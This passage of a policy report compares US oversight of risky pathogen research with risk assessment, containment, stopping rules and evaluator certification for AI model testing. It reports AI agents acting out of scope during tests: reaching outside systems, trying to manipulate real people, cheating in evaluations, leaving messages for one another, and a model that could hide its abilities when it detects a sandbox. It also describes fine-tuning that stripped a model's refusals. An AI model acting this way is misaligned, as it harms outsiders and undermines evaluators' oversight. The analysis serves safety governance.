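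The agency sends these documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members are government officials and specialists in fields that include microbiology, medicine, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 for urgent work related to a declared emergency or national security. The funding agency still makes the final decision, as the training provider CITI Program explains in its policy guide. Panel members must have no conflicts of interest, but the panel's independence is limited because the agencies that fund the research set it up and government officials sit on it.

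If the grant is approved, the virologist must follow the mitigation plan. The university's review entity checks the work at least once a year and sends any changes to the plan to the agency for approval. If the risk increases, the virologist must halt the research and report the change. If the work may now meet the definition of dangerous research, the virologist must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report such a change, the virologist and the university can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. A deliberately false statement at the start can lead to the same penalties.

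None of these arrangements has a track record yet. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance for research institutions. The institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review entities. CITI Program noticed that the policy is inconsistent about who needs one, since one passage covers institutions with potentially dangerous projects and another covers every institution that receives federal life-science money. The suspension that began in 2025 continues for all federally funded work in the potentially dangerous category until the agencies have their guidance and reviews in place.

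#### Computer-only research and publication

Research done only on computers is mostly outside these restrictions. Scientists may use federal money to build a model or design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Review begins when a proposal includes a plan to make the designed agent or alter an existing one, even though the policy states elsewhere that information alone can cause serious harm. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

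The policy's limits on publication are also light. A mitigation plan can require the virologist to tell a journal about the research before submitting a paper, and the funding terms can require steps to reduce the risk from the information. Editors "could consider" a stricter review. Universities should avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but the policy gives no one the power to block a paper. It also doesn't set up a system for sharing sensitive details with selected readers, which the NSABB had called for in 2012.

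### Approving laboratories and people

Other rules cover laboratory conditions. US laboratories follow four biosafety levels, each of which sets minimum working practices, safety equipment and building controls that add to those of the level below. The research institution and the lead scientist choose a project's level based on the organism and the planned experiment. The levels come from federal guidance, which becomes compulsory mainly when a funding agency makes it a condition of a grant. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2013 finding by federal auditors that the country had no national standards for designing, building or operating high-containment laboratories. Institutions therefore apply the biosafety levels to themselves, and working at a given level is not a form of certification.

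Institutions that receive NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material also need a biosafety committee, which must approve the containment before such work starts. At present they register the committee with NIH and report changes to it every year. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed a system closer to certification. Institutions would promise in writing to follow its biosafety policy and disclose their procedures. This assurance would need NIH's approval and would last four years. The draft would also extend the rules to toxins and to natural pathogens that cause human disease. Institutions would have to report any incident at the two highest biosafety levels and any escape that could endanger the surrounding community. The public comment period closed on 19 October.

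The Federal Select Agent Program is the closest thing in the system to a licence. Under laws passed in 2002, the government lists pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Laboratories must register before they possess, use or transfer anything on the list, and individuals need an FBI background check and approval before they get access. Officials inspect the laboratories and decide whether certain restricted experiments may go ahead. Because the programme rests on legislation, it applies to private laboratories as well as those with federal grants.

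Approving a laboratory cannot settle whether a particular experiment is wise. The NSABB found that both H5N1 projects had suitable containment and training and had been subject to select-agent inspections, yet its members disagreed about publishing the results. A list of pathogens can also become outdated. MeriTalk reports that HHS officials told auditors that adding a new pathogen during a health emergency could burden diagnostic and treatment centres with inspections and paperwork. Leaving it off the list avoids that burden but allows high-risk research on it without the programme's oversight.

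### How well the reviews have worked

Under the 2017 framework, NIH referred only four projects to HHS for special review in seven years. HHS approved two with changes, funded the less dangerous parts of another and rejected the fourth. Epstein writes that the number of referrals surprised people who had helped create the policy.

The number is also hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Several respondents may have come from the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the term. Even so, the survey suggests either that most of this research was not reviewed or that the people responsible for safety did not know what the rule covered. Either would be a serious weakness in a system that relies on researchers and funders to identify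 risky projects.

Much depended on whether officials "reasonably anticipated" that a project would create such a pathogen. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) that the framework's wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. Some scientists objected to any such test because they run experiments when they do not know the outcome. Epstein replies that a review before the research has to rely on expectations, since waiting for the result would defeat its purpose.

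NIH-funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how widely these judgements can differ. Researchers there gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins of other coronaviruses, which help a virus attach to cells, and found that the hybrids could infect human cells. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but it required the researchers to stop and report back if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the unmodified virus. Critics thought the pause should have covered the project. Others said the work did not enhance the virus's ability to spread, because the original could already infect human cells.

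In the Senate in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute for infectious diseases, denied it. According to Epstein, Paul used the term for any research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for research that required special review. NIH says that the viruses in the project were too genetically different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have produced it.

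Outsiders have little information with which to check such decisions. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that HHS published some information about the four referred projects but not the wider results of its agencies' risk reviews, although it already shared much of that information within the government. NIH alone supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving pathogens and toxins on the dual-use list. GAO recommended that HHS publish more, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of US policy, gave the 2024 rules an A minus but was disappointed by the same secrecy, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times.

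The accident record also does not show how well the oversight works. The literature that GAO reviewed identified no outbreak or illness that had definitely resulted from this research, although one of the eight experts it interviewed believed that the research had caused COVID-19. The absence of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring, because the United States has no single database of laboratory incidents. Evidence about benefits is disputed too, so reviewers have little firm evidence about either the risks or the benefits they must weigh. Seven of the eight experts thought the research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments.

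Oversight also has a gap because it relies on federal money. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The White House can set conditions on grants, but it generally needs authority from Congress to regulate research that the government does not fund. The law Congress passed in 2022 on oversight of pathogen research covers only federally funded work. Under the 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal life-science money must report their privately funded projects in both gain-of-function categories every year. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow equivalent procedures, although failing to do so could affect their chances of future funding.

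Some scientists think the 2026 policy goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued for investment in safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what specific gap another review committee would fill. Part of the answer is that few projects were referred for review in the past, but a new committee will not help if researchers still fail to identify the projects it should see.

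In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, said the policy could prove anything from "too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's text supports his concern, because it states that dangerous research should not take place under any circumstances, but a footnote to the definition of such research calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. The review body must also write its own criteria. Earlier policies set some in advance, including a requirement that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

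## Risk assessment before an evaluation begins

Before a risky pathogen experiment, American reviewers weigh what could go wrong against what the work would teach, and they can require a safer design. An evaluator can do the same before testing an AI model, and published guidance already supplies most of the steps. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), from Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), explains how to contain tests of AI models' hacking ability. AISI has described the safeguards it added after its July accident. In biology, *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, from the non-profit security organisation the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives funders questions to work through before they pay for an experiment.

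None of this guidance binds an AI evaluator. ASD and NTI give advice, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The clearest binding versions of these steps are in biology. Federally funded researchers in the US must analyse risks and benefits in writing, follow an approved mitigation plan and halt if the risk rises. That policy mostly exempts work done on computers, so it would rarely apply to a test of an AI model. The British government is considering a law on testing before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, but a duty to have models tested would not by itself require anyone to test them safely.

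### What triggers a review

A full review of every test would waste effort, because many tests consist of written questions to a model without tools. NTI avoids this problem in biology by screening projects quickly first. A project goes on to a detailed assessment if it involves a pathogen known to cause epidemics, if it could make an agent capable of large-scale harm, or if nobody knows how dangerous the agent is. The last condition suits AI well because evaluators usually test a new model when they don't know what it can do, and they should not treat their ignorance as a sign of low risk.

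ASD focuses on tests in which a model can run code or has access to tools, credentials or networks, and on tests with reduced safeguards. These conditions are easy to check because they depend on what the model can reach. But ASD applies them only to cyber work, which would leave out the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal. A better trigger would apply ASD's conditions to tests on any subject, and would also include any plan to train a model towards a dangerous ability.

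Developers may object that they do not have time for even a short review before a release. The American pathogen panel has 90 days to review an ordinary case, which is longer than AISI's most thorough rounds of testing take. Evaluators can avoid most of the delay by approving a set-up once and reusing the approval for later tests that stay within its limits. Skipping the review can also cause delays. After its accident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months.

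### The threat model

A threat model is a written account of how harm could happen. It covers what the agent can use, which routes lead out of the test and who the agent could reach through them. ASD tells organisations to work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. In AISI's hacking exercise, the main route out was the open internet connection, through which agents could reach people, other AI systems and software.

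AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people during a test, so a threat model based only on past incidents would have missed the worst of the July behaviour. However, on 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This was a hint, because a model that cheats inside a test may also look for shortcuts outside it.

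A threat model has to cover information that could leak out of a test as well as what the agent could attack. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI warned that an agent could include such information in its requests to outside services.

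The risk assessment should also consider people who might cause harm deliberately. NTI asks whether someone could steal or misuse the material and information a project produces, as well as whether an accident could release a pathogen. For an AI evaluation, that means asking who might take the model, the prompts or the transcripts.

### Likelihood, severity and value

NTI separates questions about how large a harm could be, such as how far a pathogen could spread, from questions about how likely it is. The likelihood depends on the planned procedures, the laboratory, its track record and the experience of its safety staff. NTI does not score the answers and leaves funders to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

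AI evaluators can be a little more precise, because they repeat the same test many times and can count what happens. A simple rule is to run the test only if

V > n × p × q × H

where V is the value of what the test would teach, n is the number of runs, p is the chance that an agent acts out of scope in a given run, q is the chance that nobody stops it in time, and H is the average harm if nobody does. The right-hand side is the expected harm of the whole test.

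AISI's incident report gives a p of 21% for Mythos 5 (nine of 43 runs) and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (one of 35). The count of nine is inferred from the report's totals. An agent can act out of scope several times in one run, so H has to cover the harm from a whole run, not a single action.

The rest of this example is assumed for illustration. An evaluator plans 40 runs. Most out-of-scope runs that nobody stops in time cost £100,000 to investigate and repair, but one in a thousand causes £100 million of damage. The average harm per unstopped run is about £200,000, half of it from the rare disaster. The evaluator fails to stop half of the out-of-scope runs in time with general security monitoring, and one in 20 with monitoring built to follow the test live.

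| Model | Observed rate | Expected out-of-scope runs in 40 | Expected harm, general monitoring (assumed q = 50%) | Expected harm, live monitoring (assumed q = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 (21%) | 8.4 | £840,000 | £84,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 (3%) | 1.1 | £114,000 | £11,000 |

The value of the test depends on what someone will do with the result. If there is a 5% chance that the result leads a developer to add a safeguard, and the safeguard would prevent £10 million of harm, the test is worth £500,000. If the developer will release the model unchanged whatever the score, the test is worth much less. An assessor should ask the developer or the government which decision the result could change, and get the answer in writing before the test starts.

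On these assumptions, the evaluator should not test Mythos 5 with general monitoring but may test it with live monitoring. The level of monitoring also affects expected harm more than the choice of model does. Testing Mythos 5 with live monitoring has a lower expected harm than testing GPT-5.6 Sol with general monitoring, even though Mythos 5 went out of scope about seven times as often.

#### Guessed probabilities

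The objection that most of these numbers are guesses, and that multiplying them only makes them look scientific, is partly right. Even the observed rates are uncertain. If the runs had been independent, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol would range from under 1% to about 15%. At 15%, the expected harm with general monitoring rises from £114,000 to £600,000 and the test no longer passes. The true uncertainty is larger because AISI's runs were not independent.

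The formula is more useful for finding out which guess most affects the decision. With general monitoring, the Mythos 5 test breaks even when the average harm from an unstopped run is about £120,000. Reviewers who cannot agree on an exact figure may still agree on whether the harm would exceed that. The probability of a rare disaster deserves the closest attention. If a disaster followed one unstopped run in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, the average harm would rise to about £1.1 million, and even the live-monitored test of Mythos 5 would pass only narrowly.

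A test can still be unfair when the formula gives a favourable total. The developer and the public gain from the result, while the harm may fall on a software maintainer who never agreed to take part. NTI asks funders to consider this inequity. It also sets requirements that apply however large the benefit, including that researchers show they have minimised the remaining risk. An AI evaluator could likewise refuse any test with a credible route to mass harm, whatever the total.

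### Why a clean record misleads

Running a set-up many times without an out-of-scope action does not show that the chance of one is zero. If that chance is p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Unless n is small, this p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

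If all 43 runs with Mythos 5 had been clean, the 95% upper bound on the rate of out-of-scope runs would have been about 7%. At that rate, an evaluator would still expect nearly three out-of-scope runs in the next 40. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose an evaluator carries out 300 clean runs in ten batches, and agents within a batch can read one another's messages. If one agent's decision can sway its whole batch, a cautious evaluator would use a sample size of ten, which raises the upper bound from 1% to 26%.

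The result also does not carry over to a different model or set-up. Evaluators can predict statistically how a model will do on tasks drawn from the same set, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), but it is unclear how far performance in one context transfers to another. The same limit applies to a safety record, so AISI would have learned little about Mythos 5 from thousands of clean runs with earlier models. AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra also showed that a newer model is not necessarily better behaved.

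An evaluator may also have a clean record only because it hasn't checked its past evaluations for incidents. Anthropic found its three incidents when it reviewed old transcripts, months after the first had happened. AISI began a similar audit of its past evaluations after the July accident.

### Safer alternatives

A test can pass the formula and still be a poor choice if a safer one would provide almost as much information. NTI says that research on agents capable of widespread harm should go ahead only if no safer research could serve the same public health ends. It first asks whether another method could produce the same or similar information. For example, researchers might remove functions from a virus and see what it loses, or compare existing strains on a computer, instead of making a virus more transmissible. NTI also asks whether spending the same money on something else, such as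 vaccine development, could bring similar health benefits, even if it produced different scientific information.

For an AI evaluator, the main safer method is simulation, which AISI used to study GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test would provide 70% of the live test's information, worth £350,000, with almost no risk to outsiders. The live test is then worth running only if it adds less expected harm than the £150,000 value of the remaining information. It meets that condition with live monitoring, which keeps the added harm to £84,000, but with general monitoring the added harm is £840,000 and the simulation is clearly better.

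Evaluators can also have a person or a weaker model attempt the exercise on an isolated network first, to find faulty prompts and unsolvable tasks. They then need the riskier set-up only for questions that require the strongest model and a realistic environment. AISI now checks that tasks are correctly specified and that a model can solve them by the intended route.

### Containment

AISI's containment in July protected the institute better than it protected outsiders. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025), which AISI had published the year before, helps evaluators limit a model's access to outside systems and warns that tests without adequate safeguards could put critical systems at risk. But the agents had an open internet connection, so they could do harm without escaping.

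AISI already controlled network access closely in its other evaluations and is now building such controls into its cyber ranges. Internet access used to be the default in these tests, but staff must now justify each decision to grant it. By 1 October, AISI had completed the first phase of its security work with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and had resumed most of its evaluations. It now assumes, when designing tests, that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

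ASD makes a similar assumption and cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends giving agents few permissions and only short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke. An agent that steals or misuses a credential then has less time to do damage with it.

Before each evaluation, someone should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, using the same tools as the agent, because a containment plan does not show that the containment works. Anthropic and its partner Irregular believed that their test machines were offline. eWeek reports that on 6 August Meta disclosed a similar case, in which a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access and the model exploited a vulnerability.

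#### The loss of realism

Tighter containment can make a test less informative. A model tested without internet access may score lower than it would in an attacker's hands. A model may also behave differently once it detects that it is in a sandbox. AISI's OpenClaw agent inferred that it was in one, partly from the nature of its deployment. If a model hides its abilities when it detects a sandbox, the test may give false reassurance.

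Evaluators can measure how much realism internet access adds. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained an OpenAI model to solve hacking challenges with a web browser. Even after this training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Newer models may make better use of the internet, but the finding shows that evaluators should not assume open access is essential. A local copy of the necessary software, or a short list of permitted sites, would often be enough.

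Open access does not guarantee realism either. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional. If stricter containment prevents an evaluator from testing some abilities, the evaluator can state in its results which ones. If an agent with open access harms a stranger, the evaluator may not be able to undo the harm.

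### Stopping rules

In AISI's accident, q in the formula depended far more on noticing the problem, which took three days, than on shutting down the runs, which took an hour. AISI's new monitoring can flag or block out-of-scope actions while a test is running.

Monitoring is of little use if staff do not know what should make them stop an evaluation, as OpenAI's response to its June alert showed. A risk assessment can set those conditions in advance. It might require a halt if an agent contacts an address outside the permitted list, uses a credential that nobody gave it or sends a message to a real person. The halt should cover all the agents on the task, because agents at OpenAI left messages for one another, as did agents at AISI.

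ASD advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures beforehand and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. NTI wants biologists to have a plan for pausing work and notifying the funder if they make an unexpected discovery with serious consequences. AI evaluators need a similar plan in case a model proves surprisingly capable. A high score may be harmless in itself, but it can show that the risk assessment underestimated what the model could do during the remaining runs.

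### Who signs

ASD addresses its guidance mainly to the senior leaders who authorise these tests, such as chief information security officers. A leader who signs off on a test is answerable for the remaining risk and can pay for better monitoring or cancel the work. Any restart after a halt should also require that leader's approval, since the staff who run the test have the strongest reasons to resume it.

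Internal approval does not solve the problem of self-review. A developer wants to release its model and an evaluation team wants its results, so both may persuade themselves that a risk is acceptable. NTI asks whether a qualified biosafety officer has reviewed the proposal and the laboratory, and whether the institution has set aside money and staff for safety. NTI also suggests consulting people outside the project who might be affected.

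AISI's experience suggests that separation within one organisation can help. The warning in July came from its security staff, not the team running the evaluation. AISI also planned a review by METR, an independent evaluation organisation, but only after the accident. An outside reviewer who sees the plan before the evaluation can still change it. But outside review reveals sensitive methods and unreleased models to another organisation, so it makes sense to reserve it for the tests with the largest possible harm.

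### What forces a new review

An approval should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when any of them changes. A new model is the clearest case, but new tools, wider network access, weaker safeguards or more runs than planned also change at least one term in the formula.

A risk assessment should also account for a larger computing budget, which is easy to overlook. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) showed that agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed more computing power during a test. An evaluator that raises the limit is in effect testing a more capable system, even if the model and the tasks are the same.

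News from other organizations can also invalidate a risk assessment. A rule suspending similar tests after a serious accident at another evaluator would have applied during the four days between OpenAI's disclosure and the first out-of-scope actions at AISI.

Approvals should also expire after a set period, because nobody will notice every relevant change. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The advice is for organisations defending their networks, but the reason for it, that AI models have become much better at attacking systems, applies equally to evaluators. For tests of the strongest models, an approval that lasts a few months is easier to justify than one that lasts a year.

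### Creating a dangerous model on purpose

In most evaluations, the danger comes from what an existing model does during the test. Some research aims to produce a more dangerous model, which remains a danger for as long as anyone keeps it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, and train the model further. The developer cannot take the weights back.

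Wallace and colleagues wanted to know what an attacker could make from the larger of the two models. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They carried out the attack themselves, using OpenAI's most effective internal methods for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

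The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals almost to zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser on public and private datasets. For one of these datasets, another OpenAI model, o3, inserted errors into laboratory protocols so that gpt-oss could learn to find them. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

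The biology training had the larger effect, partly because the model stopped refusing. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. The hacking training brought little or no improvement, and the model could not complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Overall, it performed below o3, which OpenAI had already judged under its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

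This test was valuable by the formula's standard because it informed a decision that OpenAI could not reverse. Its risk, however, depends less on the number of runs than on the chance that someone steals or leaks the trained model, multiplied by the harm someone could do with it beyond what existing models already allow. The chance of theft grows with the number of copies and how long they exist, so a plan should specify who may hold the model and when they must delete it.

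The extra harm turned out to be small, since other open models were almost as capable in biology, but the researchers could not be sure of that until they had trained the model. They could reasonably expect modest gains, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive training of the same general kind. Attackers' ability to retrain gpt-oss themselves would limit the added danger only if OpenAI released it. In the case that matters most, where the trained model proved highly dangerous, OpenAI would presumably have withheld gpt-oss, and would then have had a dangerous model that no outsider could make.

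An assessment of such work therefore has to plan for success. The researchers can test intermediate versions during training, as Wallace and colleagues did for biology, and agree in advance on a score at which they will stop or move the model to stronger security. They can also leave out the most hazardous steps. OpenAI had filtered dangerous biological material out of the original training data, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that restoring it might have made the model more capable. Leaving it out made the study safer but may have led it to underestimate the worst case.

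OpenAI did not release the trained models, and Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in outline. They judged that the benefits of publishing this outline outweighed the help it might give an attacker. During the hacking training, they ran the model's commands in a software container and blocked websites that contained solutions to the challenges. Blocking these sites made the scores more reliable by preventing cheating, but it did not protect the sites that the model could still visit. Wallace and colleagues saw no cheating through the browser. After the accidents of 2026, an evaluator would need stronger controls to give a much more capable model the same combination of hacking tools and web access.

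OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the trained model had not reached the High threshold in biology or cyber security. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run further biology tests, and both SecureBio and METR gave feedback. This outside help made the check more thorough than self-review alone, but OpenAI's own group still reached the formal conclusion about a model that OpenAI wanted to release. The group was also judging a model that had already been trained. When work may create a dangerous model, outside reviewers can do the most good before training begins, while the researchers can still choose not to make it.

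## Certifying the people and organisations that run evaluations

While a risk assessment covers one planned test, certification is meant to settle in advance whether whoever runs the tests is fit to do so. California passed two laws on the subject in September 2026, and a stricter bill is before Congress. All three cover an evaluator's competence and independence in detail, but contain almost nothing about whether it can run a hazardous test without hurting anyone.

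### What a certificate can cover

An official body can certify a person, an organisation, a facility or a method. American rules for the most dangerous pathogens require both that laboratories register and that individuals get their own approval. For AI evaluations, the choice of what to certify determines which failures an inspector could find.

A facility certificate would cover the test environment, including its network connections, the credentials inside it and the monitoring of agents. An inspector who tried to reach the internet from the machines that Anthropic used with Irregular would have found the open connection. AISI already knew that its agents were online, so an inspection there would have achieved less unless the certification criteria had forbidden internet access.

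OpenAI's worst mistakes were organisational. On-call staff let a run continue after an alert, and the leaders who handled the July response did not know what other teams had already seen. Certifying the whole organisation could address this by requiring a named person who can stop any run and must read earlier warnings before approving a restart. Certifying individuals would probably have changed little, because all three organisations employ specialists in this work.

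A certified method is a written procedure for running a test or interpreting its results. It makes different evaluators' scores easier to compare, but it can go out of date within months as models improve.

The usual criteria for certifying evaluators are competence, independence, security and safe conduct. A developer's own test team cannot be independent of the developer, but it can be competent, protect its models and methods, and run its tests safely. A scheme that requires independence therefore excludes in-house teams, which do much of the most hazardous testing.

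### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official status, "independent verification organization", for evaluators with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria and the procedures for withdrawing the status. The deadline applies only to these rules, so the first designations may come later, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the state must certify organisations by that date.

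Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. An organisation may accept market-rate payment from that company if the payment does not depend on the result.

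The law sets no expiry date for a designation. Instead, each organisation must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes to its governance or funding. Grounds for suspending or ending a designation include misrepresentation, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

No developer has to hire a designated organisation. Earlier drafts of the law gave developers a strong reason to, because certifying a model would have given them a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. The change weakens the incentive to use the scheme, but it stops developers from buying legal protection from a lenient evaluator.

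Legislators also dropped a plan for a seven-member state commission. The commission would have written minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety" standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June draft. The committee described the proposed verification organisations as "effectively super-auditors".

AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), applicants must provide a standard operating procedure, any certifications they hold and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, but the bill does not require an official check of their competence. The state must state on the registry that listing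 an auditor is not an endorsement.

Registered auditors may not audit their own work, and each audit team must have the necessary skills. They may not assign anyone who has worked on the subject of the audit for the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the rules would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, which would have done more to discourage leniency towards a future employer. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

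California will therefore check the competence of evaluators, but nobody will have to use them. It will also ban unregistered auditors, without checking that registered ones are competent. The ban applies only to covered audits, which examine the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that a 2025 California law requires it to publish would probably count. Testing whether a model can write attack code probably would not, so an evaluator could continue such tests without registering.

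Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system that requires more audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement.

### Federal proposals and the European panel

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would require a licence only for evaluators of the largest developers, defined as companies that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each of these companies would have to retain a licensed verification organisation, and nobody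 could act as one without a licence.

An applicant for a licence would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on granting and revoking licences. Developers in the next tier down would need a yearly outside audit. Their auditors would not need a licence, but they would need proven competence and could not have financial ties to the developer.

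The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the evaluator lost its independence, its methods became obsolete or models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives evaluators a reason to put unwelcome findings in writing. The rule on obsolete methods partly makes up for the lack of an expiry date, but only if officials notice that a method no longer works.

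Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress. Evaluators would need no licence but would register with the Commerce Department, according to *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Much of the criticism concerned the government's power to block a dangerous model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will revise the draft.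 A policy framework that Anthropic published in June had called for "qualified" evaluators, but registration alone does not show that an evaluator is qualified.

Other proposals are at earlier stages or less demanding. The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which requires third-party audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A provision approved by the Massachusetts Senate still awaits a conference between the two chambers. congress.wiki's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a bill in Congress for voluntary guidelines. Under the bill, a committee would recommend what skills and independence outside reviewers should have, and the Commerce Department would consider using laboratories already accredited for other work.

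The European Union appoints individual experts instead of certifying organisations. Its scientific panel, established on 1 June 2026, has 60 members, at least 80% of them from the EU and associated European states. The panel can issue a formal alert about a general-purpose model that poses a specific risk across the EU, and the alert allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Appointing these experts gives the Commission independent expertise but does not establish that any test laboratory is safe.

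| Scheme and status | Who receives approval | Is work banned without it? | Criteria for running tests safely | Reach inside developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813: law, with rules due by 1 January 2028 | Organisations, after a check of expertise and independence | No | None, though lapses in cybersecurity can cost an organisation its status | None |
| AB 1405: law, with registry due by 1 January 2029 | Auditors, after making disclosures | Yes, for audits of controls needed to comply with state law | None | None; applies only to audits for a third party |
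| FRONTIER Act: bill | Organisations, after a check of their independence and assessment plans | Yes, for required assessments of the largest developers | None in the bill; regulations could add some | Evaluators would assess risks from internal use of models, but in-house testers would need no licence |
| Anthropic's draft: under revision | Evaluators, by registering | Evaluators would have to register but would need no licence | None reported | Evaluators would assess developers as well as their models |
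| EU scientific panel: in force | 60 individual experts | No | Not applicable, because the panel does not certify test laboratories | The Commission can demand documents |

### Competent evaluators and safe ones

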